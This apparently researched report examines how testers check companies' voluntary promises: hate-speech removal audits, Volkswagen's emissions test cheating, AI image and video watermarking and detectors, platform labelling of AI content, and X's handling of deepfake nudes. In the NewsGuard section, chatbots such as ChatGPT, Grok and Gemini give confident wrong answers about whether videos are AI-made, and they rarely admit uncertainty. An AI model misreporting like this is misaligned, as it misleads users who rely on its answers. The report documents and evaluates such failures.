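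The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which links organisations that handle complaints about online hate, ran a separate exercise in 2019. INACH and its partners reported 432 posts as ordinary users, and the platforms removed 59%. The partners then reported 90 of the remaining posts again as trusted flaggers, and the platforms removed 40% of those. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the second covers only posts that the platforms had left up the first time. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that platforms take trusted flaggers less seriously.

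INACH's *Monitoring Report* describes a similar exercise in early 2020, with results that varied widely by platform. Twitter removed 14% of posts after an ordinary report, but it removed 20 of the 43 that the groups reported again as trusted flaggers. YouTube removed 2 of 31. Even Twitter's result does not isolate the effect of the channel, because a second ordinary report might also have got some of the posts removed. The groups could have tested this by randomly assigning the posts they reported again to one channel or the other.

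Results also depended on where the complaint came from. In INACH's 2019 exercise, Facebook removed about 80% of the posts that the main group of organisations reported as ordinary users. But *The Outliers* (Berecz, 2019) reports that Facebook removed none of the 52 posts a Polish organisation reported in the same exercise. The organisation's co-founder blamed pressure from the Polish government, which had set up its own way for people to appeal Facebook's removals. Facebook may instead have had too few moderators who knew Polish, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

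### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Regulators used to check these emissions mainly in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads as well.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Over five test routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road too, except on a hilly route.

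The BMW's result made it harder to blame the equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' emissions. But the road tests did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills and hard acceleration can raise any car's emissions, and the researchers did not know what the cars' software was doing. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were the cause, and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

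The US Environmental Protection Agency explained how the cheating worked in its notice of violation that month. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a laboratory test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

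Regulators could have carefully repeated the laboratory test for years and still gotten good results from the cars. The fault became visible only when someone measured the same cars in ordinary use.

### Did the platforms and shops recognise their tests?

Social networks could detect a monitoring round more easily than a car's software could detect a laboratory test, because the European Commission told companies roughly when each round would take place. For *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, Michalon (2025) interviewed people on all sides. Several from civil society groups believed that platforms could also spot a round from the unusual pattern of reports. One participant claimed that nobody in the relevant departments took holidays during the test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew about the rounds, but did not think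 this affected how they handled hate speech.

INACH ran separate exercises to try to find out. The groups did not tell the platforms about them, so the results could measure ordinary conduct, much as the road tests did. In the first exercise, in 2019, platforms removed or restricted 70.6% of posts, close to the 71.7% they had removed in the previous official round. In early 2020, they removed 58%, compared with 71% in an official round that had ended about a month before. However, the 58% figure came from organisations in nine countries and the 71% figure from more than twenty. Removal rates vary so much by country that this difference could explain some or all of the drop.

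*First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) made a fairer comparison by using official figures from the same five countries. Removal rates were almost the same, at 60.5% in the unannounced exercise and 62.8% in the official round. Response times and replies differed more. In the unannounced exercise, the share of reports that platforms assessed within 24 hours was about 13 points lower, and the share that received a reply was 46%, down from 64% in the official round. This would make sense if companies assigned extra staff to review reports during official rounds but applied the same rules all year. However, the groups reported different posts in the two periods, which could explain some of the differences.

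The most suspicious result came from YouTube in 2022. The official figures that Schoorl and Feijoo used for comparison showed it removing 92% of reported posts. In their unannounced exercise, which began ten days after the official round ended, it removed 37%. YouTube showed signs of assessing 64% of reports within 24 hours in the official round and none in the unannounced one. Facebook's removal rate was 61% both times, and TikTok's was higher in the unannounced exercise. The exercise involved only 269 reports across five platforms, but a drop as large as YouTube's is unlikely to be due to chance alone. YouTube may have recognised the official round, but it's also possible that the groups had found a different kind of post or that YouTube's reporting system had a fault during the three weeks of the unannounced exercise. Nobody outside the company could inspect its software or moderation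 records, whereas regulators eventually inspected Volkswagen's software.

The European Commission still tells platforms a lot about its tests. Its *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the latest round, in November and December 2025, as "mystery shopping". Again, the five platforms that received reports reviewed most of them within 24 hours. All except X regarded a significant share of the cases as disputed or errors, often because the monitors had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission has changed the method too much for these results to be comparable with those of earlier rounds. The code is now part of the framework of the EU's Digital Services Act, and the largest signatories must undergo independent annual audits of their compliance with its commitments.

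American shops may have recognised their testers too. After Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games in 2012, Consumerist joked that the chain might have become very good at identifying the FTC's shoppers. Target could also have been strict. Even if its cashiers recognised no one, 37 refusals in a row would be consistent with a true sales rate of up to 7.8%. The FTC could not tell whether Target's cashiers were as careful with other teenagers, because it had no record of what those teenagers bought.

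## Whether AI generators mark and recognise their own output

A social network can find signs of AI in a picture only if the generator left some. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit of social networks, attributes some of the missing labels to the generators. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to mark the audio and images their systems made and to build tools to tell whether a piece of content came from their own system.

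### How a file carries evidence of its origin

An image file stores text about the image, known as metadata, separately from the pixels. The simplest way to mark an image as AI-made is to say so in its metadata. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, defines a "digital source type" field in which a generator can enter a standard code for AI-made content. Many programs can read this field, but many can also change or delete it, and it doesn't prove who filled it in.

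Content Credentials add a signature, in four steps:

1. The generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds this to the list.
3. The company signs the list with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone with a checking tool can recalculate the hash, verify the signature and see whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

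The signed list is called a manifest. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing manifest proves nothing about where a file came from. A valid manifest proves who made its statements, but not that they are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that the C2PA specifications do not achieve their claimed security goals, and advises against relying on them yet for journalism or legal evidence.

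A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be a visible logo or a hidden pattern of slight pixel changes that only detection software can find. Until recently, few companies used hidden watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as known users in September 2025, although an earlier study had also found them in images from Stability AI's models. Google's version, SynthID, has since spread to other companies. By July 2026, its partners included Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

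A company can also recognise its own output without any mark, by storing a digital fingerprint of everything it generates and searching for a match.

| Evidence | Who can read it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| IPTC source field | Anyone with a metadata reader | Plain copying, but often not uploading, conversion or screenshots |
| Content Credentials | Anyone with a checking tool | Much the same as the IPTC field |
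| Visible watermark | Any viewer who recognises the logo | Screenshots and conversion, but not always cropping |
| Hidden watermark | Whoever has the detector | Many screenshots and light edits, but not always heavy compression or cropping |
| Fingerprint | The company that stores it | The loss of every mark, if the content still matches closely enough |

### What the two promises require

The White House wording let each company choose between provenance data, such as Content Credentials, and watermarks. An image with no metadata could therefore still comply if it carried a hidden watermark. Some companies do not share their watermark detectors, which makes it hard for a tester to prove that they broke the promise.

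The promise to build a detection tool did not require public access. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video generator, it had internal search tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). OpenAI could argue that these tools kept its promise, although outsiders could not use them to check a suspicious video.

### Fifty image generators

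Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) ran the broadest test of marking in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They chose 50 widely used image generators from Google and App Store searches and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They generated at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the files' metadata, ran the C2PA checker and two watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation.

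The study found machine-readable marks in images from 19 of the 50 systems (38%). Twelve used metadata (Content Credentials in five cases) and eight used hidden watermarks, with Gemini using both. For five of the 19, only some of the images had the mark.

| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| An app using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
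| A model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Signatories of the White House commitments ran five of the products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. All five marked their images, but so did Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI, which had not signed. The results therefore give little reason to think the pledge caused the marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies had their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping AI-made pictures out of their training data and off their platforms.

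A model's output was often marked on one platform but not on another. Stability AI's DreamStudio added a hidden watermark, but the researchers found none in images from two of the company's models on Hugging Face. This probably did not breach Stability AI's pledge, which covered only models more advanced than those it had in September 2023, because both of these models were older.

Visible marks were rarer. Only nine systems added one, and five of those let users turn it off, in some cases for a fee. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid marks that customers notice. *AI Watermarking* cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

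The 38% figure may be too low. The researchers could have missed hidden watermarks that had no public detector. A few systems also had no download button, and saving their pictures another way may have removed the metadata.

Marking seems to be much more common among the commercial video models that developers now use. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports on 605 clips bought from 19 models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Eighteen of the 19 models attached metadata about the clip's origin, although nine of the models supplied only one clip each. Voluntary pledges can't fully explain this, since ten models used a metadata format from a Chinese national standard, and China has rules that require labelling.

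Some of these marks were weak evidence of who made the clip. xAI's Grok signed each clip with a certificate from an issuer that it had created for that clip alone. Anyone could do the same, so the signature does not prove that the clip came from xAI. The one clip from Runway's Gen-4.5 failed validation, even though its certificate traced to an issuer on C2PA's list.

### Two ways to download a Sora video

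OpenAI made an unusually exact promise about Sora. *Launching Sora responsibly* stated that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata", and the *Sora 2 System Card* said the same of "all assets". A single video without this metadata would contradict the promise.

*OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a video. Most users could download only videos with a moving Sora logo. The post's author checked one of these with both the official Content Credentials website and C2PA's command-line tool and found no credentials. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download videos without the logo, and the author did find credentials in a video downloaded that way.

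A reader objected that Content Credentials are not a watermark, and that OpenAI might have meant something like SynthID by "invisible provenance signals". The author answered this objection by pointing out that OpenAI had also promised C2PA metadata by name.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's software saved a new copy of the video when it added the logo, and did not sign the copy. That would have been an oversight, but it would still have broken the promise. The author thought the harm was small, because the logo already told viewers that the video came from Sora. The post describes only a few downloads, all through the web version on a Windows computer, so it can't show how common the problem was.

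A journalist at the technology news site The Decoder got a different result in January 2026. The site's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video saved with Sora's download button kept its credentials, but one saved through the browser's menu had none. OpenAI may have fixed the download button by then, or the journalist may have had a Pro account. The browser result is weaker evidence against OpenAI, since a company has less control over files saved without its download button.

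OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published that March, repeated that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata and mentioned no exception or fix. Its claim about visible watermarks had narrowed from "all outputs" at launch to "many outputs". OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, so nobody can repeat the test.

### Asking chatbots about Sora videos

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether three chatbots could recognise Sora's output (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts made 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims, including one that showed an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. They removed the Sora logo from a copy of each video and uploaded both versions to each chatbot. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for the videos with the logo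 and 40 for those without. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Grok attributed one video with the logo to "Sora News", which does not exist.

OpenAI promised to develop a tool to recognise its own content, but it had never said that ChatGPT was that tool. It therefore did not break its promise when ChatGPT missed 37 of 40 times on OpenAI's own videos without the logo. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged to NewsGuard that the chatbot can't tell whether something was made with AI. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with Google AI, so Gemini's failures on Sora videos did not break a promise either.

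In a second, smaller test, NewsGuard checked Google's advertised claim that Gemini could recognise pictures from the company's own image generator, Nano Banana Pro. The analysts removed the visible watermarks from five of these pictures, and Gemini identified all five. They did not run an equivalent test on ChatGPT or Grok because OpenAI and xAI claimed no such ability. Gemini's result is encouraging, but with only five pictures it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

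The main test still shows that the chatbots rarely told users they could not detect AI-made content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. More often, they gave a confident wrong answer. When The Decoder's journalist also showed ChatGPT a Sora video that had Content Credentials, it replied that the video had none.

### How well companies' own detectors work

Meta made a firmer claim for the detector it released in July 2026 with its Muse Image generator. Meta said on its website that the tool could identify the company's own AI images even after cropping. Reuters generated 40 images and tested each one before and after cropping it to between about a third and a half of its original size. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of the cropped versions, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online.

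This is good evidence against Meta's claim, because the versions of each image differed only in cropping. According to EBU (2026), Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the watermark. That explanation is technically reasonable, but Meta had promised more on its website. The test can't show how the tool would handle lighter crops.

Google's detector has also made the opposite mistake. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the detector flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A company that promises to determine whether content came from its system must also avoid flagging real photos as AI-generated.

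Gemini's answers about SynthID have also been inconsistent. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it repeatedly about an altered image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said that Google's AI tools had been used on the image, but said the opposite in the third test. Schenk (2026) reports in *Warning* that Gemini also contradicted itself about a single video file and appeared to mix up results within a chat. In such cases, the watermark detector may have worked properly and the chatbot may have misreported the result. Testers should therefore ask about each file in a new chat.

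OpenAI released a public detector in May 2026, almost three years after it signed the White House commitments. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the tool checks for Content Credentials and SynthID, which OpenAI began adding to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API at the same time. The company extended the tool to audio in July. If the tool finds neither mark, it draws no conclusion, because the marks may have been lost. It can therefore confirm that OpenAI made an image but cannot rule it out.

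### Thirteen companies and six detectors

New rules on AI-made content took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes how the publication and the human rights organisation WITNESS then looked for detectors from thirteen companies with enough users for the California law to apply. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, and makers of AI avatars, voices and music. Indicator and WITNESS left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or videos.

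Seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image Indicator and WITNESS had made with the same company's generator.

The companies without detectors seem, in Indicator's view, to be breaking the California law, but not all of them are breaking a voluntary pledge. Some, such as Midjourney, never signed the White House commitments, which did not require a public tool anyway. In the EU, building a detector was partly voluntary. The 82 companies that signed the relevant section of a code of practice agreed to build one, while other providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way.

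Google widened its promise in October, when *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website that checks for content from Google and some of its partners. Missing a partner's image could now count against Google's detector, whereas missing NewsGuard's Sora videos could not. But *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries, which makes it hard for outsiders to test the detector on a large sample. OpenAI offers developers an API for checking files, and organisations can apply for higher limits.

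## The same AI images posted to five social networks

A mark in a file helps viewers only if the platform reads the mark and shows a label. Many large social networks have promised to do this. Indicator tested five of them in October 2025 and again in March 2026 by posting images and videos it made with AI. Even the best platforms in the second round left a third of the files unlabelled.

### What the platforms promised

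Some of the promises that Indicator quotes are broad. In February 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important to "help people know when photorealistic content they're seeing has been created using AI". That May, a LinkedIn vice president said the company wanted everyone to be able to "accurately identify AI-generated images and video". In September, a Google vice president spoke of "helping people better understand how a particular piece of content was created". None of the three executives specified in these statements which files would get a label, so one unlabelled picture does not contradict what they said.

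The companies also made narrower promises, which are easier to test. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. Meta said the same year that it would use them to label AI-generated images, and Pinterest said so in April 2025, but neither mentioned video.

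### Indicator's two audits

In the first audit, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator published 516 posts, each with an AI-made image or video, on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

For the second audit, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what he posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

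The size of these improvements is uncertain because the two samples differed. The October posts included content from TikTok's own tool, while the March files came only from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% may therefore reflect only the different mix of files. Google had also started adding C2PA metadata more consistently by March, so a platform that already read this metadata would have labelled more of Google's files without changing anything.

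The evidence that TikTok improved is stronger. In October it labelled no AI videos made with other companies' tools, but in March it labelled about a third of a sample made entirely with such tools. Google's better marking may have contributed.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October results. They told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress and would get better. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Five months later, Instagram was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved.

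### One Sora video on eight platforms

The Washington Post ran a smaller test in October 2025. Its journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in the video's description, where viewers had to click to see it.

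One platform in eight is not a compliance rate of 12.5%, because most of the eight had not promised to label this file. Pinterest and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had promised to label only images. Snapchat had no apparent connection to Content Credentials. The result counts most clearly against TikTok and LinkedIn, which had both promised to label AI-made video, but one missing label from each is little evidence of how often they failed. By the formula for zero successes, a single failure is consistent with a true labelling rate of up to 95%.

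All eight platforms, including YouTube, also removed the Content Credentials. A Google spokesperson told the Post that "adoption will take time and this work is ongoing". Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X and OpenAI did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

A missing label does not prove that a platform failed to read the mark. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

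### Which marks each platform reads

The percentages in the March audit make more sense when broken down by generator. Meta AI put the IPTC digital source type in its files' ordinary metadata. Google and OpenAI used the same IPTC vocabulary but placed it inside a C2PA manifest, and they used different versions of the C2PA specification. The table shows which files each platform labelled, according to IPTC. A dash means IPTC gives no separate result.

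| Platform | Meta AI (IPTC field) | Google (C2PA) | OpenAI (C2PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Some | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| LinkedIn | None | All | All |
| Pinterest | Yes | None | All |
| TikTok | None | – | – |
| YouTube | None | – | All |

Instagram therefore appeared to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn the reverse. Pinterest seemed to read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex way of recording the information.

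LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score, but LinkedIn missed Meta's files and Pinterest missed another company's. If Indicator posted equal numbers of files from each of the three companies, missing one company's files would produce a score of 67%. Without Meta's files, LinkedIn would have scored 100% and Pinterest 50%.

This breakdown helps separate a format mismatch from neglect. If a platform labels every file in one format and none in another, as LinkedIn did, its labels work and it probably just lacks software to read the second format. If a platform misses many files in a format it can read, a mismatch can't explain the missing labels.

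Instagram apparently ignored C2PA, and it labelled only some of the images from Meta AI, whose format it could read. If a third of the 105 images (35) came from Meta AI and all 15 of Instagram's labels were on those, Instagram left 20 of them unlabelled.

A platform's failure to read a format can itself be a form of neglect. The breakdown shows which format the platform could not read, but not whether the company was struggling to add support for it or had never tried.

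### Coalition members that could not read the standard

During both audits, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the standard that was supposed to let platforms recognise one another's files.

They have a partial excuse, because joining C2PA does not oblige a company to use its standard, and a platform that supports one version may fail on a file that uses another. LinkedIn did use the standard and handled both Google's version and OpenAI's. It missed only Meta's files, which Meta had not marked with Content Credentials. LinkedIn could also have read the IPTC field, but its specific promise was about Content Credentials.

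This excuse is much weaker for Meta. The company had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI-made images, and two years later Instagram apparently ignored them. LinkedIn's results show that a platform could read them. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have "the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. IPTC promotes metadata standards, so Quinn has an interest in their adoption, but Instagram's later results support him.

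In response to the October audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, said that if real technical obstacles are slowing companies down, they should name them so that others can help. This would be useful because an outsider can't tell from the phrase "work in progress" whether a platform is waiting for a new version of the standard or has assigned nobody to the job.

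David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went further, saying the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This seems too broad, since LinkedIn labelled every file from Google and OpenAI, though it fits Instagram's record at the time better.

### Ten generators in September 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that covered more generators. The researchers used tools from ten companies to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026, they used an empty account to post all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. They checked for labels after 24 hours.

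The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table also gives separate counts for files with verifiable Content Credentials and for files from the platform's own company. For TikTok, the second group consists of files from CapCut, a related video editor.

| Platform | All files labelled | Files with Content Credentials labelled | Own company's files labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
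| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 | 2 of 2 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 | 2 of 2 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

Instagram had gone from apparently ignoring Content Credentials to labelling every file that had them. The different mix of generators doesn't explain the change, because Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies in Indicator's March audit. If it had still been labelling one image in seven, as it did in March, the chance of it labelling all five would have been about 1 in 17,000, assuming the uploads were independent. Meta was evidently able to fix the mismatch within six months.

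Other platforms had gaps that a simple format mismatch can't explain. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files and YouTube missed OpenAI's video. YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. The September video came from OpenAI's developer playground, so it may have differed from the earlier ones, or YouTube's software may have changed, but one file isn't enough to determine which.

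X's 7 labels out of 17 are not a compliance rate in the same sense, because testers have no specific labelling promise to compare them with. The company doesn't say how it detects AI content and doesn't require users to label it.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at posts by ordinary users. They searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "storm" and "trump" and examined 400 of the posts by hand. They identified 43 as deepfakes, which they defined as realistic fakes that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label.

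This rate is lower than the 61% for the test uploads, perhaps because users often post files that have lost their marks. It is a better measure of what viewers see than of whether platforms keep their promises, since a promise to label marked files doesn't cover unmarked ones. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes.

### When a platform misses its own company's output

The most damaging result of the October audit was that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. A company that runs both the generator and the platform can choose the mark and build the software to read it, so it can't blame another company's format. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool in the same audit, which shows that platforms could label their own generators' output.

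Either product may be at fault. Google was adding C2PA metadata less consistently in October than in March, so YouTube may have received some files without it. That would partly excuse the people who run YouTube, but it would not excuse Google, because Google controls both products.

Instagram's failure to label some of Meta AI's images in March is the clearest evidence of a broken promise. Meta had said it would label images in which it detected industry-standard signs of AI. Meta AI's images carried such a sign, and Instagram labelled some of them, so it could detect the sign. The main alternative explanation is that something removed the metadata from the unlabelled images before Instagram checked them.

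By September, all four platforms in the newer audit labelled their own company's files. But the researchers had only one or two such files for each platform, so they could easily have missed occasional failures.

### Human-made work labelled as AI

When Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, it appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). The new label is less likely to be false but gives viewers less information, because it can appear on a photo with a small AI edit or on a picture made entirely with AI.

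These errors can happen even when the platform reads the metadata correctly, because an editing tool may record that it used AI without making clear how much of the picture it changed. Other errors come from software that guesses from the content itself whether AI was used. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (August 2026) reported that platforms were wrongly flagging the work of people who take pride in not using AI.

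In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal process for human-made work wrongly labelled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove labels added by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

Indicator's October audit and the September uploads used only AI-made files, so they can't show how often platforms mislabel real photos. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five users' posts that a platform had labeled as AI, though the researchers saw no clear signs of it. These could be platform errors or fakes good enough to fool the researchers.

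### One tester's accounts and devices

Indicator found that the device used to upload a file affected whether the file got a label. This makes Instagram's 14% harder to interpret, because a phone or an app may convert a picture before sending it and lose the metadata. Meta was responsible for the missing label if Instagram's own app lost the metadata, but it had a better excuse if the phone's software did.

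Mantzarlis made and posted all the March files himself, and Rijsbosch and colleagues posted theirs within a short time from a single account. The results within each test may therefore be too alike to count as independent. Testers could learn more by posting each file from several accounts and randomly assigning each upload to a phone or a computer.

Results also depend on where the tester looks. A June 2025 audit by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found that Instagram did not show its AI labels on its website. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that it now does. But in a sample of posts from August 2026, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description. A tester who counted only directly visible labels would have given YouTube no credit in the Washington Post's test, making the result zero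 out of eight.

### Which promises have become law

Some of these practices are no longer voluntary. The main legal duties in the European Union and California are:

| Duty | Who must comply | Where | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made output so that software can detect it | Providers of AI generators | EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly disclose deepfakes | People and organisations that use AI to make them, except for purely personal use | EU | 2 August 2026 |
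| Offer a free tool that detects the company's own output | Providers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | California | 2 August 2026 |
| Detect and display information about a file's origin, and avoid removing it | Large online platforms | California | 1 January 2027 |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The extra four months for existing generators, described in the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), ended this week. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The law firm Reed Smith points out that the Act does not require anyone to mark content from before August.

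Article 50 puts these duties on those who provide or use AI generators, and does not directly require a social network to label its users' posts. The relevant EU law for platforms is the Digital Services Act, which requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to society and lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the Act does not directly oblige platforms to use these markings, although EU guidance on elections recommends them. A missing label in Europe may therefore be evidence that a platform is managing a risk badly, but it does not automatically break the law.

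California's rules for platforms are more specific. The legislature added them to the state's AI Transparency Act in 2025 and revised them in a law the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces, requires a large platform to check files for data about their origin. If that data identifies a file as AI-made, the platform must show this clearly and let users inspect the details. The platform also may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed this kind of data.

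A format mismatch is sometimes a legal excuse, because platforms may ignore data that is not compatible with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". A platform would struggle to argue that this exception covers Content Credentials, particularly if its owner sits on C2PA's steering committee. The exception probably doesn't cover the IPTC field either, since IPTC is an established standards body, but the courts may have to decide. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

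If someone removes the marks before uploading a deepfake, a platform in California will still have nothing to display. Platforms can ask users to disclose AI content, and Meta is now relying on this more. In December 2026, Instagram put more responsibility on creators to label AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook is changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Outsiders could test whether Facebook does this by posting similar AI videos with and without a label and comparing how many people see them. They would need many posts, because audiences vary widely even for similar videos.

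## The same deepfakes reported to X by two routes

X (formerly Twitter) has its own rule against posting nude pictures of people without their consent. In a 2024 audit, Qiwei and colleagues tested whether X applied that rule to AI-made nudes by reporting some through its copyright form and others through its nudity form. X removed every picture they reported for copyright infringement and none of those they reported through the nudity form.

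X's nudity policy covered sexualised deepfakes and threatened whoever first posted one with immediate and permanent suspension. The policy was a voluntary commitment, because no US federal law then required platforms to remove such pictures. Copyright complaints, by contrast, are backed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A platform that ignores a valid DMCA notice can lose its legal protection if the copyright owner sues over a user's post.

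### Fifty posts and fifty reports

The researchers used an AI model to make one nude picture of each of five invented women. They opened ten X accounts within three days of one another and posted all five pictures from each account, for a total of 50 posts. To keep the accounts alike, they left out profile photos, had each account follow 10 to 15 popular accounts on subjects such as cooking and pets, and put the same three pornographic hashtags on every post.

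The researchers sent the reports from five more accounts, one in the name of each invented woman. They reported the pictures from five of the posting accounts under X's nudity policy, writing as the woman pictured that the photo was of her, that she did not consent to the post and that X should remove it immediately. They reported the pictures from the other five as infringements of the woman's copyright. They sent a separate report for each post, to make it more likely that different reviewers would handle them, and kept watching the posts for 21 days after the last report.

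| | Copyright reports | Nudity policy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours (average 20.3) | – |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Average views per picture | 7.4 | 9.1 |

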